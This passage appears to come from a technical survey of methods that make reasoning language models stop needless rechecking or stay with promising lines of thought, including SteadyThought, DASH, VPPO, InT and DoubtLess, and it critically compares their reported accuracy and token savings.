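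The method starts with traces from the model on older competition problems. GPT-5 marked the sentences where the model began to check an earlier result, and judged whether each check had found an error. About 10,000 checks were stored this way. When the model begins a check on a new problem, a small classifier detects it, and a search finds the 30 stored checks whose surrounding text is most similar. If more than 80% of those found no error, the software inserts a sentence telling the model to stop checking the result and move on.

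The wording of this sentence matters. After a plain "No need to check", the model sometimes wrote "Wait, but let me check" and began again, which triggered another interruption. It worked better to say that the matter was closed and point the model to the next step. The researchers also switched the detector off for three steps after each interruption to prevent loops.

They compared this with suppressing every check that the classifier detected. The table shows plain averages of the changes on five mathematics sets, because the averages in the paper don't match its own rows:

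| Model | All checks suppressed: accuracy (points) | Tokens | Selected checks suppressed: accuracy (points) | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | −1.2 | −14% | +0.9 | −11% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | −2.3 | −11% | −0.8 | −8% |
| QwQ-32B | −2.1 | −14% | +0.1 | −10% |

(The abstract advertises savings of up to 20.3%, but that figure comes from suppressing every check. The selective version saved at most 16.8%.)

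The selective version was more accurate than the blanket one in all 15 comparisons, which covered every model on every test set. Part of the advantage must come from interfering less. But the selective version kept about three-quarters of the token savings, so if it had picked checks at random, we would expect about three-quarters of the accuracy loss. It lost much less than that. Among the methods tried here, this is the best evidence that choosing when to intervene helps. Compared with the untouched models, however, the selective version saves tokens but has about the same accuracy.

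### Steering with a smaller model

DoubtLess, from October 2026, saves the most tokens for the least accuracy. It uses a small model to work out which words lead to more checking at each point in the trace. At every step, the small model reads the large model's trace twice, once after an instruction to be brief and once after an instruction to be thorough. The software then adjusts the large model's scores:

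new score = large model's score + α × (small model's score when brief − its score when thorough)

Luo and Chen set α to 5 and sampled at a temperature of 0.6, so small differences have large effects. Suppose the large model gives "But" a probability of 20%. If the small model gives it 16% when brief and 20% when thorough, the large model's probability falls to about 4%, assuming the other candidates are unaffected. If the small model gives it 20% both times, nothing changes. The method can therefore make a word less likely in one place and leave it unchanged in another, which NoWait can't do. The small model can't introduce words that are unlikely under the large one, and the large model's score for ending the trace doesn't change.

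DoubtLess, using Qwen3-0.6B to steer Qwen3-32B, cut thinking tokens by 31% on 528 problems in mathematics, science and programming. Accuracy fell by 0.9 points (95% confidence interval: a loss of 2.8 to a gain of 1.0). Luo and Chen call accuracy unchanged, but a real loss of a point or two is quite possible. When DoubtLess was applied to a version of Qwen3-32B already trained for brevity, accuracy fell by 1.2 to 1.7 points on each of three tests, again within the margin of error.

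A simpler method, instructing Qwen3-32B itself to be brief, did nearly as well. It saved 25% of tokens and lowered accuracy by 1.0 point. The case for DoubtLess is stronger on models that respond less to such instructions. On two mathematics sets, DoubtLess saved 25% of EXAONE-4.0-32B's thinking tokens and 40% of Granite-4.2-30B's, compared with 8% and 14% for the instruction. Its accuracy was about two points higher than with neither method, though this was measured on only 70 problems.

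To check that the small model's advice was responsible for the change in trace length, Luo and Chen applied the same adjustments to randomly chosen words among the likely candidates. The traces then stayed almost the same length. The advice can also be too strong. On AIME 2025, doubling α to 10 lowered the score by 7.8 points, and replacing the 0.6-billion-parameter model with a 1.7-billion-parameter one at the same α lowered it by 22.2 points. A developer would need to tune the method for each pair of models.

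On AIME 2025, DoubtLess reduced the number of rounds of checking, mostly after the right answer had appeared, but it did not eliminate doubt. The word "wait" became slightly more common per thousand tokens. In runs where Qwen3-32B was correct both with and without DoubtLess, the method shortened the text before the answer first appeared by 18% and the text after it by 56%. Some useful checks remained, including one that restored a solution to an equation after the model had wrongly rejected it.

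Accuracy didn't rise when so many of those extra rounds were removed, as it should have if models often overturned right answers during them. Overturning may be too rare for a test of this size to detect the benefit of preventing it, or the lost checks may have corrected about as many wrong answers as the right answers they would have overturned. Luo and Chen didn't count changes in each direction, so their results can't show which explanation is correct.

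## Can training teach a model when to stay with a line?

Training can reduce how often a model switches approaches and rechecks its work without making it less accurate. It's less clear that the model learns when to stay with a line of reasoning, because most of the results would look the same if it had only learned to write less. The methods below depend on problems with known answers, and none has been shown to work on open-ended tasks.

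### Finishing the dropped thought

SteadyThought (October 2026), by Peng and colleagues, builds training examples from a model's own abandoned thoughts. It splits each trace at blank lines and counts a break as a thought switch if the next piece opens with one of nine phrases, such as "alternatively" or "another way", or if token entropy is high on both sides of the break. The entropy test catches changes of approach that don't start with one of those phrases. Peng and colleagues chose the lowest entropy threshold at which at least 80% of the detected breaks were real changes of approach, so up to a fifth of the detected switches may be false.

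The model then gets the question and one of its thoughts, and has to finish the solution from there. While it writes, the software makes words such as "wait", "but", "however" and "check" very unlikely. If the model reaches the right answer, the thought counts as promising. In the invented trace about multiples of 3 and 5, the model would see the question and its sentences about blocks of 15. If it then reached 41, the thought would count as promising.

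Each promising thought gives a pair of texts. The preferred text is the forced completion, c, and the rejected text is everything the model originally wrote after the thought, o. For a question Q and a thought T, the loss is

loss = −log σ( β × log π(c | Q, T) / |c| − β × log π(o | Q, T) / |o| − γ )

where π is the probability that the model gives to a text, |c| and |o| are the lengths in tokens, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). In words, the loss falls as the tokens of the completion become more likely, on average, than the tokens of the original. Dividing by length matters because the completion is usually much shorter, and a short text has a higher total probability just because it has fewer tokens.

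For the smallest model, β was 2 and γ was 1. Suppose the average log-probability per token is −0.4 for the completion and −0.3 for the original. The expression in brackets is then 2 × (−0.4) − 2 × (−0.3) − 1 = −1.2, and the loss is 1.46. If training raised the completion's average to 0.5 above the original's, the expression would be 0 and the loss would be 0.69.

Peng and colleagues collected about 1,800 to 2,100 pairs per model from 1,051 olympiad-level problems. They tested the trained models on three mathematics sets (MATH-500, AIME 2024 and GSM8K) and one set of programming problems. The table gives the changes relative to the untrained models, with a separate average for mathematics:

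| Model | Tokens, all four sets | Accuracy, all four sets (points) | Accuracy, mathematics (points) | Accuracy, programming (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | −30.0% | +1.9 | +1.5 | +2.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | −34.5% | +4.0 | +1.5 | +11.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | −19.3% | +2.3 | +1.5 | +4.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | −20.4% | +2.9 | +2.8 | +3.3 |

The last column may overstate how well the training transfers to programming, which was absent from the training data. SEAL, which discourages good and bad switches alike, matched or slightly beat SteadyThought's programming accuracy on the three larger models, though SteadyThought used fewer tokens. Qwen3-8B's gain of 11.4 points also starts from the suspiciously low score that made TIP and NoWait look good on the same problems.

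The gains in mathematics are small but consistent in direction. Most of them come from AIME, where each model answered 30 problems eight times. Qwen3-8B's gain of 2.5 points is therefore six more correct answers out of 240.

Some of these gains may come from a token limit. Every response had to fit into 14,336 tokens, and the untrained models averaged between 9,000 and 11,300 on AIME, so many of their responses must have come close to the limit or hit it. In the paper's main example, Qwen3-8B has to find three coefficients. Before training, its trace contains the right values, but the model keeps checking them by other methods until it runs out of tokens. After training, it answers correctly in 7,413 tokens. With a higher limit, the untrained model might have answered correctly too.

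The savings also depend on the entropy threshold, which shouldn't matter much. At a threshold of 1.3, Qwen3-8B used 55% fewer tokens on MATH-500. At 1.0 and 1.6, it used 27% and 25% fewer, and its gain on AIME shrank to 0.8 points. Peng and colleagues picked 1.3 for how well it detected switches, not for its test scores. But it's strange that the middle value saved about twice as much as the values on either side, and part of the 34.5% may be luck in a single training run.

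### What a finished thought proves

SteadyThought comes closer to a proper test of underthinking than the earlier measurements did. Wang and colleagues showed other models the answer and had them judge whether a thought was promising. SteadyThought has the model that produced the thought finish it without seeing the answer, which is used only to check the result. A correct result therefore shows that the model could get from the question and that thought to the right answer at least once.

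A passing completion doesn't show that dropping the thought was a mistake, because almost any thought would pass on an easy problem, and Peng and colleagues didn't compare the completions with fresh attempts.

The completion also leaves out everything that came before the thought, so a good thought can fail if it uses a result from earlier in the trace. Peng and colleagues had DeepSeek-V4-Pro review a sample of the discarded thoughts, and it judged about 8% of them potentially viable. Leaving out the earlier trace can also make a doubtful thought pass, because the model's reasons for leaving it are no longer in the context. Training uses the same shortened context, but in normal use the model has the whole trace when it decides whether to switch.

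SteadyThought can reject the original text even when it ends in the right answer. If the invented trace had gone on to reach the correct answer, 41, by counting multiples directly, SteadyThought would still have trained the model to prefer finishing the blocks. That is reasonable if the aim is to save tokens. But many pairs may then contrast a short correct solution with a long correct one, which teaches the model to be brief more than it teaches it to judge when to stay with a line.

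In every SteadyThought training pair, the preferred response also stays with the current line rather than switching, so the model has to infer from these examples when it should leave one. When a forced completion fails, SteadyThought discards the thought, though some of these cases could have shown the model a line it was right to leave.

The contrast within each pair seems to matter. When Peng and colleagues trained the 1.5-billion-parameter model only to imitate the completions, its accuracy on AIME fell by 5 to 7 points, whereas training with the preference loss raised it by 3.3 points.

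### Scoring a trace by its candidate answers

DASH (July 2026), by Lee and colleagues, deals with answers that a model reaches and then abandons. It splits a rollout at each candidate answer, which it finds by searching for phrases such as "the answer is", and compares each answer with the key. The text leading to an answer gets a positive advantage if the answer is right and a negative one if it is wrong, whereas GRPO gives the whole rollout a single advantage.

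Suppose a model writes 41, confirms 41, and then changes its answer to 47. If the advantage has size 1, the tokens get:

| Part of the trace | GRPO | GRPO with DASH | Dr. GRPO with DASH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beginning to the first 41 | −1 | +0.1 | +0.1 |
| First 41 to the second 41 | −1 | +1 | +0.5 |
| Second 41 to 47 | −1 | −1, growing to −3 | −1 |

DASH thus separates the reasoning that led to the right answer from the reasoning that led away from it. In the version built on GRPO, the penalty also grows as the model gets further from the right answer. If the model went back from 47 to the correct answer, 41, the text in between would get a positive advantage, so DASH also rewards the model for correcting a wrong answer.

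Each further confirmation in a row earns less, so that the model can't collect credit by repeating 41. Lee and colleagues write that the first arrival at a right answer gets full credit. But on a literal reading of their formulas, text before the first candidate answer gets only the weak +0.1. The first recheck would then earn five to ten times as much as the reasoning that found the answer, which is odd for a method meant to discourage rechecking.

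DASH also gives partial reward to a rollout that reached the right answer and then changed it, and gives more if little text followed the change. This lets the model learn from groups where every final answer is wrong but some rollouts were right along the way, whereas under plain GRPO it learns nothing from such groups.

Lee and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Nemotron model on 16,500 mathematics problems:

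| Training | OlympiadBench | Minerva Math | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.9% | 55.1% | 60.5% | 46.1% | 55.65% |
| GRPO | 67.3% | 53.3% | 61.8% | 45.4% | 56.95% |
| GRPO with DASH | 68.0% | 52.6% | 62.1% | 47.2% | 57.48% |
| Dr. GRPO | 66.7% | 53.3% | 62.2% | 50.3% | 58.13% |
| Dr. GRPO with DASH | 67.6% | 57.4% | 65.3% | 47.5% | 59.45% |

The best version of DASH beats Dr. GRPO by 1.3 points on average. Most of that comes from Minerva Math, where the model answered each problem only once. Without Minerva, the average gain is 0.4 points.

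On AIME 2025, DASH scored 47.5% and Dr. GRPO scored 50.3%, although the paper's conclusion claims that DASH did best on this test set. Lee and colleagues found that models changed right answers to wrong ones most often on it, so DASH should have helped most there.

The ablation results are another reason for caution. Lee and colleagues removed one component of DASH at a time, and average accuracy fell from 57.5% to 54.6% without the partial reward, 55.3% without the growing penalty, 56.7% without the special treatment of the text before the first answer, and 56.8% without the discount on repeated confirmations. They conclude that all four components contribute. But all four reduced versions also scored below plain GRPO, at 56.95%, and two scored below the untrained model. Either DASH works only with all four components, or differences of a point or two between training runs are mostly noise.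 The second explanation seems more likely, especially since the best version of DASH, built on Dr. GRPO, doesn't use the growing penalty.

DASH changes behaviour more clearly than accuracy. Phrases that mark an abandoned approach fell 41%, from 1.80 per trace with Dr. GRPO to 1.07 with DASH, while responses stayed the same length. Shorter responses therefore don't explain the drop, which makes DASH a useful complement to SteadyThought. However, counting these phrases doesn't measure how often the model abandoned promising thoughts or overturned answers. If the model drops an approach before its first candidate answer, DASH provides no way to judge whether that approach was any good.

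### Keeping the sound opening of a failed rollout

Other methods look for the first error in a failed rollout and protect the steps before it. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Save the Good Prefix*, found that 88% of 3,000 wrong rollouts began with at least one correct step, and that on average the first 34% of the steps were correct. Their method, VPPO, uses a 7-billion-parameter judge to score each step. It treats the first step that scores below 0.8 as the error and gives the text before it half the reward of a right answer.

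VPPO raised average accuracy across eight mathematics test sets by 1.4 to 1.9 points compared with GRPO, on three Qwen3 models with 4 or 8 billion parameters. As a side effect, rewarding the whole opening taught the models to split their work into many small numbered steps, so that more of it came before the error. Liu and colleagues reduced this splitting by not rewarding the last part of the opening.

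To show that sound openings are valuable, the researchers took AIME 2025 problems on which a model had failed 32 times and sampled 32 continuations from the opening of each failed attempt. At least one continuation succeeded on 8 of the 30 problems. But the openings may have added nothing, because a problem with 32 failed attempts could get up to 1,024 continuations. If a model had a 0.3% chance of success regardless of the opening, it would fail 32 times in a row 91% of the time, and would succeed at least once in 1,024 attempts 95% of the time.

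A fairer comparison comes from Yang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *InT*, published the same month, January 2026. They gave Qwen3-4B-Instruct one of its own failed rollouts together with a reference solution, and asked it to find the first wrong step and write a replacement. They then sampled continuations on 334 problems that the model had failed 128 times:

| Continuing from | Problems solved at least once | Success rate |
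|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 40 | 0.10% |
| The sound opening | 31 | 0.07% |
| The opening and the wrong step | 29 | 0.07% |
| The opening and a replacement written without the reference solution | 47 | 0.17% |
| The opening and a replacement written with it | 80 | 1.56% |

(The paper gives 32 continuations per problem, but that many couldn't produce 40 solved problems at a success rate of 0.10%. The figures would fit 128.)

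On these very hard problems, continuing from a sound opening worked no better than starting over. The replacement step did help, but most of its benefit came from the reference solution. This agrees with Bulut's finding that existing text rarely makes an otherwise unsolvable problem solvable. *Re²* (2026) goes further by identifying wrong responses where continuing from the opening does worse than solving the problem again, and training models to restart when a line of reasoning looks unpromising.

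InT then trains the model to imitate the opening and the replacement, but not the rest of the solution, before applying ordinary GRPO. Yang and colleagues report an average of 33.7, compared with 28.3 for GRPO alone. That average includes the training problems, where InT's lead is largest. On the four test sets alone, InT averages 34.9 and GRPO alone averages 32.0, a gain of about 3 points.

In *Credit Assignment with Resets in Language Model Reasoning*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) had models locate their own first error without a reference solution. Their method, SRPO, goes back to the step before the error, samples four new continuations, and trains only on the new text. With OLMo-3-7B on programming problems, about half of the model's guesses were at or before the error that Claude Opus 4.5 identified. These guesses left an error-free opening, and at least one of the four continuations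 succeeded 28.7% of the time, compared with 16.3% when the guess came too late. Going back to a random step, by contrast, did about as well as GRPO. So it matters where the model resumes, and a small model can choose that point better than chance.

However, none of these three methods treats a premature switch as an error. In the invented trace, "Alternatively, count the multiples directly" begins a valid approach, and the first mistake is the misremembered rule about overlaps. VPPO would therefore reward the switch along with the other steps before that mistake. These methods may make a model less likely to go wrong after a good start, but they cannot teach it that leaving the blocks of 15 was a bad decision.

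### Can a model learn this from problems with known answers?

All five methods need an answer key, but they differ in what else they need:

| Method | Needed besides the answer | What it preserves | Largest model trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| SteadyThought | A way to detect switches | Thoughts that the model can finish correctly | 32 billion parameters |
| DASH | Candidate answers that software can extract | Text that leads to a right candidate answer | 14 billion |
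| VPPO | A separate judge of steps | Steps before the first error | 8 billion |
| InT | A reference solution | Steps before the first error, plus a correction | 4 billion |
| SRPO | A model that can find its own errors | Steps before the first error | 14 billion |

DASH needs the least compute because it requires no extra sampling or second model, but it provides no training signal when a trace states only one answer. Models that judge individual steps have had little chance to learn what a repair looks like, because public data with labelled steps contain few examples of what happens after an error (*Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, 2026).

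The shared assumption is that a model can learn from problems like these when to stay with a line of reasoning, and then apply this elsewhere. The best evidence is SteadyThought's performance outside mathematics. On sets of multistep, commonsense and medical questions, Qwen3-8B used 34% fewer tokens after training and was 1.3 points more accurate. On Chinese exam problems, it used 58% fewer tokens and gained 2.4 points after training only on English problems, so the training must have done more than suppress a list of English words.

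But fewer tokens at the same accuracy isn't evidence of good timing. On the same multistep, commonsense and medical questions, NoWait saved 36% of Qwen3-8B's tokens and raised its accuracy by 0.9 points. If a blunt ban on certain words does almost as well, the results can't show that SteadyThought taught the model which switches to avoid. (On the 1.5-billion-parameter model, SteadyThought did better, with a gain of 3.1 points compared with 0.2.)

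A right answer also doesn't fully show whether a model should have stayed with its line. *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* points out that stopping helps only if the current answer is more likely to be right than the one the model would eventually give. If two traces each have a 50% chance of ending right, but their current answers have a 75% and a 25% chance of being right, the model should stop in the first case and continue in the second. Likewise, a model should stay with a thought only if staying is more likely to succeed than switching. If staying works 60% of the time and switching works 80% of the time, the model should switch, but SteadyThought, using a single completion, would still mark the thought as worth keeping in 60% of cases.

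Checking answers against a key also doesn't separate good reasoning from luck or a shortcut. Gai and colleagues trained models on Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle, and found logical shortcuts in 13.3% of correct responses where the model settled on its answer early, compared with 6.2% where its confidence grew gradually. A method that rewards reaching a correct answer and then sticking to it would reinforce shortcuts as well as good reasoning.

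There is no evidence either way for open-ended tasks. An essay or a research plan has no candidate answer to extract and no answer key to check it against. Lee and colleagues write that such tasks would need other signs of drift, and Samanta and colleagues leave tasks without checkable rewards as an open problem. Proofs are a partial exception, since software can check them if the model writes them in a formal language, but none of these papers includes a test of this.

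Evidence on larger models is also limited. DASH's advantage over GRPO was 0.5 points on the 4-billion-parameter Nemotron model, 1.5 on the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-3-think and 4.1 on the 14-billion-parameter Phi-4-reasoning-plus. Different developers trained these models in different ways, so the increase may be unrelated to size. SteadyThought saved a smaller share of tokens on its two larger models than on its two smaller ones, though accuracy improved on all four.

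### Does trained persistence make a model cling to wrong answers?

A model that learns to stay with its first idea will do worse whenever that idea is bad. Such cases are common. *The Image Still Has a Say* (2026) studied Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that reasons about images, and reports that in 33.8% of its multiple-choice errors, it had settled on the wrong option by the middle of its reasoning and never changed it.

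Peng and colleagues tested whether training with SteadyThought stops models from recovering when their reasoning is wrong. They collected responses in which DeepSeek-V4-Pro judged the first thought to be wrong, and had the models continue from that thought before and after training. Training raised accuracy from 13.2% to 20.3% for the 1.5-billion-parameter model and from 23.5% to 26.6% for Qwen3-8B, and made the continuations about 30% shorter. So the training didn't stop these models from recovering, at least from a bad start.

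The test measures whether the final answer was right, not whether the model left the bad line sooner. The token limit again favours shorter continuations. Qwen3-8B's continuations averaged 9,830 tokens before training, so some probably hit the limit. A model could become slower to abandon bad lines and still score higher because it finished more often. The test also starts from wrong approaches and doesn't cover wrong candidate answers, which may be harder for a model to abandon.

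DASH's results on that second point are encouraging. Lee and colleagues report that models trained with it often recovered better from a wrong candidate answer on AIME. In correct traces, the DASH model noticed and resolved about twice as many contradictions as a model trained with GRPO (0.92 per trace compared with 0.47). In one geometry problem, the GRPO model tried eight substitutions without finding its misunderstanding and ran out of tokens. The DASH model noticed that a distance was impossible, worked out which circle was inside the other, and got the right answer in about half as much text. One would hope for this behavior from a method that rewards repairs, but this is a single example.

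Other experiments show that persistence and recovery can conflict. In *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning*, Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B to recover from bad openings. They took problems the model almost always solved, found its rare failures, and made it continue from a point in each failure where it had about a 50% chance of success. Average accuracy on five mathematics sets rose from 40.6% to 44.5%, while ordinary training on the same problems had almost no effect.

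The trained model recovered better when Kim and colleagues gave it a wrong opening. But when they gave it a correct one, it benefited less than models with ordinary training, because it was more likely to leave good reasoning. They call this drawback mild, and the overall gain in accuracy supports that. Still, the result suggests that training a model to leave bad lines can also make it quicker to leave good ones. SteadyThought may have the reverse problem, making a model slower to leave bad lines.

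A badly chosen reward can discourage a model from correcting its mistakes. *CRoS* (2026) examines a reward meant to make models depend on their written reasoning. Researchers insert mistakes into a trace and reward the model if its final answer changes, so a model that notices and fixes the mistake loses the reward. On Countdown, models trained this way explored and corrected themselves less.

Methods that stop a model early run a similar risk, since they also have to decide when an answer is final. *Early Stopping in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) finds that most of them fail mainly by stopping too soon, on both gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3.5-4B. According to *Stop When Reasoning Converges* (2026), a model may also give the same wrong answer for several steps in a row and then correct it. A model that had learned to treat a repeated answer as settled would stop before correcting it.
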